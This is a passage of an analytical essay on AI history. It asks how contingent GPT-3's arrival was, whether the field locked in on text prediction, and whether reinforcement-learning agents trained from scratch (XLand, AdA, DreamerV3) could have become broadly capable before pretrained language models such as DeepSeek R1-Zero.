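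|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 | Earlier |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 | Response |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 | Response |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 | Continued from Meena |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 | Response |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | NVIDIA and Microsoft | October 2021 | 530 | Continued from two projects older than GPT-3 |
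| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | Begun before the GPT-3 paper, then sped up |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | Probably in part a response |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 | Deliberate replication |

Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. It came two years later, but the delay is weak evidence that replication was hard. The project took an estimated 78 days, including 33 days of training, with a core team of 11 people. The final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI had paid, partly because chips had improved. Meta could probably have done it earlier at a higher price.

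Smaller groups were short of resources. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but had to settle for a model with 20 billion weights, even though a cloud company, CoreWeave, supplied chips for free. Rethink Priorities concludes that the main obstacle for most developers was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of engineering skill. Google and DeepMind had both, but they held back because they did not know how useful such models would be or how reliably they improved with scale.

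Cottier's study puts numbers on the delay. He examined nine language models, including GPT-3, using papers, interviews and his own estimates of compute and cost. To work out when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, he combined three estimates:

- The average trend in training compute reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after its publication. He gave this a weight of 30 per cent.
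- Leading language models are often about ten times above the trend. Allowing for this moves the expected date to July 2020, two months after publication. This received 50 per cent.
- A researcher who had trained large language models said that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This received 20 per cent.

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

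so GPT-3 arrived about 11 months early, with a 90 per cent interval from 5 to 17 months. The interval looks more precise than it is, as Cottier acknowledges, because the first two estimates rely on the same data. The average also conceals a disagreement between 2 months and 25. The trend for average systems is the weakest of the three, since nobody expects a record-breaking model to be average. Without it, the same weights give about five months.

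An expected date also differs from the date when someone would actually have built the model. Cottier thinks that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with an interval from 1 to 18 months. He estimates that if OpenAI had kept its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws private, another organisation would have found an equivalent model or the scaling laws in six months, with the same interval. He concludes that multiple discovery played little part in the spread of such models. For the arrival claim, the estimate suggests nearly the opposite, because a second discovery within 18 months would be unusually close by the standards of the history of science.

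We can check these estimates against the two most advanced rivals. If GPT-3 sped up Gopher by 18 months, the top of the interval, DeepMind would otherwise have finished it in mid-2022. GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much compute as Google's Meena. At the growth rate of 4.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Google would have matched GPT-3's compute in about nine months, by October 2020, though it might have kept training chatbots. Both dates are early enough for the arrival claim.

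In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, published soon after GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had more people and money than OpenAI but hadn't built a model like GPT-3 because they didn't believe scale would be enough. In his view, OpenAI was betting, like a start-up, on an important truth that its rivals had missed. Cottier's interviews support the claim that belief in scaling mattered more than resources. But they also show that DeepMind was already at work while it looked inactive from outside, so Gwern probably overestimated how isolated OpenAI was. He also thought that networks of this kind had only needed cheap computing, and that anyone who scaled them up would find the same thing, so his essay doesn't argue that the outcome was deeply contingent.

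### What if there had been no OpenAI?

A world without GPT-3 would still have GPT-2, which much of the later work relied on. NVIDIA modelled its 2019 text predictor Megatron on GPT-2, then released the code. Developers used later versions of that code for OPT-175B, Jurassic-1 and EleutherAI's model. Irving had come to DeepMind from OpenAI. A world without OpenAI would also lack these contributions, so Cottier's six-month figure can't apply to it.

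Without OpenAI, its researchers would have worked elsewhere and made up some of the loss there. Sutskever came from Google Brain. In February 2016 Brockman wrote to Musk that Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, about $1.25 million a year. Amodei says he came to believe in scale while working on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014, before OpenAI existed. The belief in scale that Gwern saw at OpenAI might then have developed at Google, where researchers had far more chips but less freedom to use them all at once.

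Meena is the best evidence that the work would have continued. It was part of a line of chatbot research that Google had begun by 2015, and its developers had reason to want a better chatbot even without GPT-2. A delay of two or three years seems a reasonable guess, which would put the first comparable model in 2022 or 2023. That is late for the arrival claim but doesn't refute it.

It is less certain that a public product would have appeared without OpenAI. Google had a capable chatbot by 2020 but kept it internal for three years. Without a competitor, it might have done so for much longer and used language models to improve search and translation, which would have given investors little reason to fund text prediction. OpenAI's decision to let outsiders use its models may therefore have been more contingent than its decision to train them. Cottier found that public excitement about GPT-3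 rose sharply when people with access began posting examples on Twitter, not when OpenAI published the paper, which it had written to avoid hype.

### How a small lead grows

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 paper how small events can decide which of two technologies prevails. Developers arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B. Some of them, whom Arthur called R-agents, naturally prefer A. They receive

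a + r × (number who already use A)

from choosing A, and

b + r × (number who already use B)

from choosing B, where a is greater than b. The number r measures how much each earlier user adds, for instance by writing software or training people whom others can hire. An R-agent will still choose B if B's lead in users is greater than (a − b)/r. Suppose a is 10, b is 6 and r is 0.5. Once B is more than eight users ahead, even the people who prefer A choose B.

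The same holds in reverse for developers who prefer B. Because the two groups arrive in random order, the lead shifts back and forth until it crosses one of the thresholds. After that, every developer chooses the same technology. Arthur called this lock-in. The winner may be the technology that would have been worse if both had been fully developed.

The mathematician George Pólya's urn gives a simpler picture of why early events matter most. Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but before the first draw it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, so red has a 50 per cent chance of a final majority. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue. The final share x then has probability density 2x, and the chance of a red majority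 is

∫ 2x dx from ½ to 1 = 1 − ¼ = 75%

One draw has moved the chance by 25 percentage points. If the urn already held 50 balls of each colour, a red draw would raise the chance only from 50 to about 54 per cent.

If red stands for text prediction and blue for agents, the draws before GPT-3 had favoured blue. Agents had the publicity of AlphaGo, the larger training runs until 2020 and the confidence of leading laboratories. If blue had won three of the first four draws, red would have had only a 19 per cent chance of a final majority. Text prediction overtook agents after trailing them, which is unlikely if early luck decides everything and neither colour has an advantage of its own.

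Pólya's urn also produces a milder result than lock-in, since the chance that either colour ends with more than 90 per cent of the balls is only one in five. Near-total dominance requires stronger feedback, such as making the chance of drawing a colour proportional to the square of its number of balls. Whether AI research has feedback that strong depends on what developers gain from following the leader.

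### What developers gain from following the leader

The slower tools that Merity complained of are part of a wider feedback loop in machine learning. Fishman and Hancox-Li write that researchers who leave the leading approach also have less experience to draw on and are less likely to attract attention or money. Each decision to stay with the leading approach makes it easier to stay the next time, and a field can then continue in one direction without learning much. In metric learning, which trains systems to judge how similar two things are, Fishman and Hancox-Li report very little progress over a decade after accounting for increased computing.

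Their argument is mainly about neural networks and the transformer, and it applies less strongly to the choice between text prediction and agents. An agent trained from scratch uses the same chips and most of the same software as a language model, and often the same kind of network. A researcher who moves from text to agents therefore gives up much less than one who abandons neural networks. Megatron and similar tools made large text predictors easier to build, but NVIDIA's faster chips helped both kinds of research.

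Benchmarks and particular types of model can also reinforce each other, as *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues. Researchers build models that do well on the accepted tests, then design new tests around what those models can do. MMLU, a test released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. An agent that was excellent at planning but knew no English would do no better than chance on it, so researchers who use such tests to judge progress towards general AI will barely notice an improvement in agents that can't read.

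Revenue probably has the strongest effect. Before 2020 neither route earned much, so a lab could move researchers from one to the other without disappointing customers. Once a company sells access to a language model, its customers help fund the next one and reveal what the current one does badly. No company had a comparable product based on an agent trained from scratch. Talented people went to the companies with customers because those companies could offer the highest pay and the largest computing clusters.

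These effects explain how one company's change of direction could become hard for the whole field to reverse. They grew mostly after GPT-3, so they can't explain why OpenAI chose text.

### Was the lead deserved?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis spent much of the 1990s arguing that economists see harmful lock-in where there is none. Their best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard, which people often cite as an inferior design that survived because typists had already learned it. They found that the evidence favoring the rival Dvorak keyboard was poor and came partly from tests in which its inventor, August Dvorak, was involved. A lasting lead may mean that the leading option is better, or at least good enough that switching isn't worth the effort.

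Now suppose that a red draw adds two red balls to the urn, while a blue draw still adds only one blue. Red's share then approaches 100 per cent whatever the early draws were, though they affect how long this takes. Someone who saw only the final urn couldn't tell whether red came to dominate through luck and strong feedback or because red draws added more balls.

Text prediction overtook agents while agents had more money and publicity, and it did so at OpenAI, which had invested heavily in agents. The company had skilled staff, working software and a world-champion system, and its leaders changed direction anyway after comparing results. They may have judged wrongly, but they weren't simply following the crowd. This is some evidence for Liebowitz and Margolis's argument as applied to the original choice.

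It is weaker evidence about the years after 2020. Liebowitz and Margolis reserve their strongest criticism for claims that people persisted in an error they could have known about and profitably corrected. Anyone who had known in 2021 that agents trained from scratch would soon overtake language models could have made a fortune by funding them, but nobody is known to have had that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a field can also settle on the worse option when nobody could have known better at the time. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that people can only learn whether an alternative would be more effective by investing a similar amount of time and energy in it. An investor who waits for proof before funding agents may wait indefinitely, because the proof would cost billions.

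### How much money can a rival raise?

Researchers pursuing alternatives to language models raised money without much difficulty in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the field was not strongly locked in. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds systems that learn a model of the physical world instead of predicting text. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning without human data, a direct return to the agent route. Each company raised about $1 billion in 2026, before it had a product.

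A billion dollars is about 20 times the total cost of GPT-3, on Rethink Priorities' central estimate, so either company could afford an experiment that would have been very serious by 2019 standards. Their founders had also kept their reputations and research programmes while language models dominated, which gave investors someone to back. At least some researchers therefore seem able to pursue alternatives to language models.

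Language-model companies raised far more in the same year. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*, which was more than a hundred times what either newcomer had raised. Excitement about language models probably also helped the newcomers raise some of their money for agents, since investors who had watched OpenAI grow were keen not to miss the next company like it.

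Lock-in therefore seems to be a weak obstacle to a company starting, but a much stronger one to it catching up. Since GPT-3, no agent trained from scratch is publicly known to have used as much training compute as the largest text predictors, and $1 billion isn't enough to buy that much in 2026. A new company would first have to show impressive results with far less compute than its competitors, as Radford did with the sentiment neuron.

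## Could agents trained from scratch have got there first?

The largest agents of the 2010s had plenty of computing power, but each trained on a single game. The main promise of the agent route was that an agent in a varied enough world would develop general abilities because it needed them. Nobody had tested this when funding shifted to text prediction, and some leading researchers still think the idea was sound. The best evidence comes from experiments, most of them published since 2018, on how well agents' skills transfer to worlds they didn't train in.

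### The case for reward

David Silver and Richard Sutton have made the fullest case for agents. Sutton developed many of the basic methods of RL, and Silver was his doctoral student. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, which Sutton co-wrote, give the example of a squirrel. The squirrel only has to avoid hunger, but to do so it must recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the place. The argument for building AI in the same way runs roughly as follows:

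1. A single number, received over time, can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. In a rich environment, earning that reward takes many abilities, including perception, memory, planning and, where there are people, language.
3. An agent that earns a great deal of reward there must therefore have those abilities.
4. A powerful enough agent can learn to earn it by trial and error.

A successful agent has, by definition, whatever abilities success requires. Whether one number can represent every goal is partly a conceptual question, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a published reply, argues that it can't. The answer matters a good deal to anyone choosing an agent's goals, but it matters little here, because a lab could also train an agent from scratch with several separate rewards.

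The claims about what rich environments demand and what agents can learn in them are empirical. The article's evidence is AlphaZero, the Atari agents and robots that learned to grasp objects, and Silver and colleagues concede that these examples are far narrower than an animal's world. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that they keep asserting the thesis without specific evidence. This is a little harsh, because they call their central claim about learning agents a conjecture, but the evidence is thin.

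"Reward Is Enough" also offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which is the most important question in deciding whether agents could have got there before text predictors. If an agent needed a million years of practice to become generally intelligent, the paper's thesis would be true, but text predictors would still get there first.

Language shows how much experience an agent might need. Silver and colleagues expect an agent to learn English by sharing a world with people, where it gains by understanding a warning or negotiating for food, and not in an isolated simulation. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest in training language models on little text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. At that rate, the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 would take about 39,000 years to hear, if we count a token as a word. An agent that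 learned as efficiently as a child could learn language from one household, but no agent of the 2010s came close to that efficiency. An agent that learned only as efficiently as GPT-3 would need about 39,000 households to talk to it for a year.

### The case from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a related argument about the future in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. The data an agent generates from its own experience improves as the agent does. They suggest that rewards could come from measurements such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels, which a neural network could combine to suit a user's request.

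Neither the claim that human data is running out nor the claim that today's algorithms are already powerful enough for the change has been settled empirically. In mid-2026 the AI publication Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, found little hard evidence that enlarging language models would soon stop working.

Silver and Sutton write that agents trained in simulations in the 2010s "did not leap the gap" to open-ended real-world problems, where rewards are hard to define. In their account, the field largely discarded learning from experience because systems trained on human data could do so many more things. So two of the strongest advocates of agents accept that text predictors became broadly capable first, and they attribute this more to the merits of human data than to fashion. They also think the time is right to return to learning from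 experience, partly because AI agents can now operate computers through the same interface as people, but the agents they cite are built on language models.

Sutton was less conciliatory in September 2025, when Patel interviewed him for *Richard Sutton*. He said that large language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen. Patel suggested that pretraining gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that a starting point has to be a belief about something that can turn out true or false, and that a language model has no goal against which to judge whether it said the right thing. When Patel pointed to models that win gold medals in mathematics, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world.

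Sutton's historical argument is stronger. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that people could always start with human knowledge and add the scalable method later, but that in practice they get locked into the first approach. AlphaGo and AlphaZero fit this pattern. But the approach based on human knowledge usually leads at first, and the general method overtakes it only later. If language models are another instance, as Sutton expects, the order claim is true but the necessity claim is false.

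Sutton also has an answer to the objection that a reward carries too little information. His agent learns a model of the world from everything it senses, and reward is a small part of that. To pursue distant goals it uses temporal-difference learning, which rewards a step when it improves the agent's own forecast:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V is the forecast of future reward, r is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future as before, and δ is the correction. Suppose a chess program rates its position at 0.5, captures a piece, and then rates the new position at 0.6. With no immediate reward and γ at 1, δ is 0.1, and the program becomes more likely to make that capture again. Sutton says the same process would let an agent work for ten years to build a company. This works well once the forecasts are roughly right, but the agent can learn them only if it sometimes succeeds, and beginners rarely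 succeed at building a company.

In the interview, Sutton and Patel disagree most deeply about what sets people apart from other animals. Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin veneer on top. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate the last. Sutton accepts this but regards imitation as a small addition to trial and error. He may be right about the science of intelligence, but the order claim is about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work. Language is most of what matters for that work, and an artificial squirrel couldn't draft a contract or explain a tax form.

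### Karpathy's reply

A month later, Andrej Karpathy told Patel that the field's turn to games was "a misstep". His own web-browsing agents at OpenAI had earned rewards too rarely to learn.

Rewards are sparse on real computer tasks because an agent acting at random rarely completes one. Suppose a web form gives a reward only when the agent has typed the correct five-letter surname, and the agent starts by pressing letter keys at random. It will succeed about once in 26⁵ attempts, or 11.9 million. If the designer rewards each correct letter, the agent needs about 26 attempts per letter, or 130 in all, but someone has to design such rewards for every form and every other task. A language model can read the instruction and type the name on its first attempt.

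Karpathy concludes that a network needs a good representation of the world before it can learn to act in it. "You have to get the language model first," he told Patel. He doesn't think animals are a counterexample, because evolution built in abilities they would otherwise have to learn. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, which is too soon to have learned to run by trial and error. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning works.

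Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for learning, not knowledge, since the three gigabytes of human DNA can't specify every connection in the brain. If he is right, researchers might find such an algorithm and skip pretraining. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pretraining teaches a network to learn as well as filling it with facts. He suspects that the facts hinder the network. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees with Karpathy that researchers tried agents too soon, but disputes his view that people use little reinforcement learning when they think.

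Karpathy worked on these agents, so he knows first-hand why they failed, but he is also speaking with hindsight. He says he was suspicious of games at the time, yet his own alternative failed too, and calling it "too early" is more favorable to him than calling it "wrong". His evidence supports the claim that agents needed good representations before they could do office work. It supports less strongly the claim that those representations had to come from language, because an agent can also learn representations by predicting what it will see next.

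### How far did skill carry?

In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents learn a skill or memorise their training levels. The agent has to reach a coin at the far end of each level, and a program generates as many levels as the researchers want, with different obstacles and enemies. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels and then tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on. There was a gap even with 16,000.

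A year later, their Procgen benchmark extended this to 16 games. In some of them, an agent needed as many as 10,000 training levels before it did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Larger networks generalised better. These results are encouraging for supporters of agents, because training on more varied levels overcame memorisation. They also expose a weakness in most earlier results, since researchers usually tested an Atari agent on the same levels it had trained on. But Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and tested whether it could play new levels of that same game.

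OpenAI tested a wider kind of transfer in 2019. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Sutskever had hoped for this escalation from self-play. Baker and colleagues then gave the agents five new tasks in the same physical world, such as remembering how many objects had gone out of sight, and trained them further. On three of the five, the agents did slightly better than agents that started from random weights, so they had learned very little from hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek that was useful elsewhere.

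DeepMind's XLand, from July 2021, was the most direct attempt to supply the missing variety. It was a three-dimensional simulation in which a program generated both the landscape and the rules of the game. An agent might have to put a purple cube near a yellow sphere while another agent tried to keep them apart. The training program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. DeepMind trained five generations of agents on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent in the last generation took 200 billion steps.

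These agents could make some progress on nearly all the generated test tasks, and they coped with hand-made games they hadn't trained on, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When they didn't know what to do, they often moved objects around until something worked. After another 100 million training steps, they could learn some complex games that agents starting from scratch couldn't learn at all. The early training had therefore taught them something generally useful within XLand, but nothing they could use outside it, because XLand consisted only of coloured shapes, ramps and simple relations such as "near" and "holding". They received their goals as combinations of these relations, not as English sentences.

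In 2023 DeepMind followed XLand with AdA (Adaptive Agent). The new version of XLand had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, many with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. AdA had several attempts at each task. Its weights didn't change between attempts, but a transformer let it remember earlier ones, so it could experiment and then use what it had found. On new tasks it improved about as quickly as human players. It also did better with a larger network, a longer memory and a larger pool of training tasks.

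AdA is the closest that an agent trained from scratch has come to GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. AdA could pick up a new task after a few attempts. Both gained this ability through slow training on a great many tasks. But GPT-3's tasks came from the web, so it could quickly pick up translation, arithmetic and trivia tasks, while AdA could quickly pick up other games in the same simulated world.

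DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced the same month, used one method with the same settings on more than 150 tasks. It learns a compressed model of its environment that predicts what will happen next, and then practises inside those predictions. It was the first system to mine diamonds in the game Minecraft without using human recordings. Mining a diamond takes a long sequence of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues gave a reward for each of twelve stages on the way and made blocks break faster than usual. They trained a new network for each task, so no single agent was general. The Minecraft agent learned representations without any text, which Karpathy's argument would lead one to doubt was possible, but those representations covered only Minecraft.

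### Languages that agents invented

Sutskever had also hoped that cooperating agents would develop a language. At OpenAI in 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel put agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent could send abstract symbols and had a goal that might involve another agent, such as getting it to go to the red landmark. The agents came to use different symbols for actions, landmarks and one another, and combined them into short messages. To get this result, Mordatch and Abbeel had to reward the agents for keeping their vocabulary small.

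Also in 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues showed how much depends on such pressure. In their game, one agent saw one of 64 objects, each with a shape, colour and style, and another had to ask it about two of these. With a large vocabulary, the agents solved the game almost perfectly by using something like a private code book, with no separate words for "red" or "square". They began to combine words in a more human way only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and took away one agent's memory. In 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents left to themselves gave their most common meanings the longest messages, the opposite of what people do.

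These experiments were small, and richer worlds might have produced richer languages. But agents can invent words only for things they need to talk about, and these worlds lacked many things people talk about, such as mortgages and fevers. Even if the agents had developed a full language, people wouldn't have understood it. Somebody would still have had to teach the agents English, probably by training them on English text.

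### Method, variety or effort?

None of these experiments produced anything like general knowledge or human language. Three explanations are plausible, and experiments could in principle tell them apart.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The method was wrong | Keep the worlds and compute the same; change the way the agent learns | Skills begin to carry over to unrelated tasks |
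| The worlds had too little variety | Keep the method and compute the same; widen the range of worlds | Skills carry further outside that range as it widens |
| Researchers withdrew effort too early | Keep the method and worlds the same; add compute | Skills keep spreading up to the scale of the largest text predictors |

The evidence for variety is the most consistent. More levels helped in CoinRun and Procgen, and more tasks helped AdA. In each case, though, the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks or a very similar one. Nobody has shown that going from a million playground tasks to a billion makes an agent any better at office work. The kind of variety may matter far more than the amount, in which case no number of tasks from a generator of coloured shapes would have been enough.

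Method mattered too, as results in Minecraft show. In 2022 another OpenAI team led by Baker pretrained a network on 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. The same reinforcement learning starting from random weights earned almost no reward. A few months later DreamerV3, which used a different learning method, got as far as diamonds from scratch, without human data. The comparison isn't exact, because Baker's agent had to use a mouse and keyboard while DreamerV3 had simpler commands for crafting. Still, it suggests that the failure of one method to learn from scratch doesn't mean the whole route would fail.

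Sutton himself thinks an important part of the method is missing. When Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown the transfer that a general agent would need, he replied, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," and he included language models in that. In his view, networks generalise well only because researchers keep adjusting them until they do. Patel also asked why DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned the rules of its games for itself, needed separate training for each game. Sutton said nobody had tried to build one agent for all of them. That is a fair defence of MuZero, but agents still had no known method of generalising in 2025, let alone in 2017.

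The claim that researchers gave up too early is partly right. DeepMind was still running ambitious experiments in 2021 and 2023, well after GPT-3, and AdA was still improving with scale. But by the standard set at the beginning, the agent route was never fairly tested, because no agent trained from scratch has had both a varied world and the compute of a leading text predictor. AlphaGo Zero had the compute, and XLand had at least some of the variety.

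Agents trained from scratch would probably not have become broadly capable before text predictors, even with several times the funding they had. To overtake GPT-3, a laboratory in 2017 would have needed a world that contained offices, documents and people who talk, and a method that learned from it far more efficiently than any then known. More money would have paid for more chips and more games. It might also have led to a better method, but funding can't reliably produce research breakthroughs by a given date. These experiments leave open whether such agents could eventually become broadly capable.

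### Learning from experience in 2026

The shortage of worlds may be easing. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, produces an interactive three-dimensional scene from a written description, so nobody has to program each one. The publication Transformer reports that an agent can stay in such a scene for only a few minutes and do little more than walk around and jump. The scenes also lack reliable physics. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, a start-up that sells such systems, told Transformer that the current general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

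These generated worlds couldn't have helped agents in the 2010s, because they depend on the same large networks and recorded data that made language models possible. Companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry to get more of that data. An agent that started from random weights in such a world would have skipped pretraining, but it would still have depended heavily on human data. SIMA 2, an agent that DeepMind tested in worlds made by Genie 3, was built on Gemini, Google's language model.

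Other researchers have trained systems on human recordings instead of text. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 to predict what happens in over a million hours of video, then used a small amount of robot data to teach it to control an arm. The model could then use the arm to pick up and move objects it hadn't seen before. Hafner's own group returned to human data in 2025 with Dreamer 4, which learned to reach diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of people playing, without practising in the game. These systems are evidence against the idea that text is the only useful starting point, but they are consistent with the necessity claim, which covers human data of every kind.

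Silver wants his company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself, without such data, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). The company has no product and no publicly known technical results of its own.

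The best recent result from its staff predates the company. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning there, worked with Silver and others at DeepMind on a system that discovers its own learning rule. In 2025 they reported that a rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat human-designed rules, both on those games and on Procgen, a benchmark not used in the discovery. This is real progress on method, and it resembles the search for a learning algorithm that Patel attributes to evolution. But only the rule carried over to Procgen, and the agents that used it still had to learn each game from scratch.

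Sutton has founded a company too, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives their target as a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. They can build on a result from 2024, when Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession. The network gradually lost the ability to learn. Its accuracy on a new task fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the two-thousandth, no better than a much simpler model. Resetting a few little-used units at a time prevented the decline. An agent that learns for years will need something like this, though a network that keeps its ability to learn doesn't necessarily learn new tasks faster because of the earlier ones.

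Supporters of learning from experience also disagree about where that experience should come from. Sutton and Javed believe that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to learn in the world itself and keep correcting what it knows. That would avoid the narrowness of XLand, but it would give up AlphaZero's great advantage of playing millions of games in a few days. Silver and Sutton acknowledged in 2025 that an agent learning from physical experience has to wait for the results of its actions, such as the outcome of a drug trial.

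## Does the later success of reinforcement learning show that pretraining had to come first?

While Silver and Sutton argued for a return to learning from experience, the companies that sold language models were already spending heavily on reinforcement learning. They applied it to pretrained models, and it worked far better than it had on Karpathy's web agents. The results show why a good starting model helps so much, but they are weaker evidence that pretraining on human text was the only way to get one.

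### Sample, check, reinforce

RL with checkable rewards uses questions whose answers a program can mark, such as a sum with a known result or a coding problem with tests. The model writes several answers to one question, and the program gives each a mark of 1 or 0. Training then makes the successful answers more probable and the others less so. In DeepSeek's version, answer i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

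where rᵢ is its mark, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. If two answers out of sixteen are right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each right answer scores about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to these scores, with limits that stop the model from changing too fast.

If all sixteen answers are wrong, every mark equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right some of the time, much as an agent in self-play needs an opponent that it sometimes beats. When each answer has probability p of being right, the chance that n answers include at least one success is

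1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, a set of sixteen will include at least one right answer 81 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 in a billion, that falls to about 1 in 60 million. DeepSeek's best-known run generated 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million in all. At 1 in a billion, the whole run would have had about half a per cent chance of producing even one right answer.

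A network with random weights would do much worse than that. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. A designer could improve the odds by making the network choose a whole number from 0 to 999, the answer format of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A random guess would then be right about once in a thousand tries, which is often enough for training to start. But the rewards would go to lucky guesses, and the network would still have to learn to read the questions.

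### R1-Zero and its starting model

Developers usually train a model on worked examples of the behaviour they want before they begin RL. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from a base model with 671 billion weights, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. It prompted the model to reason before answering. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was marked off in the required format.

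On the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy with one answer per question rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the work, lists the single-answer figure as 71.0. The model's answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during RL. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added some examples of readable reasoning when training R1 itself.

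R1-Zero was trained without human examples of reasoning only in the stage after pretraining, though it is sometimes taken as proof that a model can learn to reason without them. DeepSeek says the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on many examples of reasoning. Some web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

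DeepSeek tested whether this second source explained the result by repeating the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After RL, the model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9 per cent for the version tuned to follow instructions. The gain therefore didn't depend on copying a reasoning model. But Qwen2-Math-7B had also learned from human text, so the experiment doesn't show whether RL could have worked without that text.

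The choice of base model made a large difference. DeepSeek first tried RL on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A base model with 32 billion weights reached 47.0 per cent after more than 10,000 steps of RL. The same model reached 72.6 per cent without any RL when DeepSeek trained it to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1. The RL method matters too. The survey lists a score of 60.4 per cent for another team's method, VAPO, starting from the same 32-billion-weight model.

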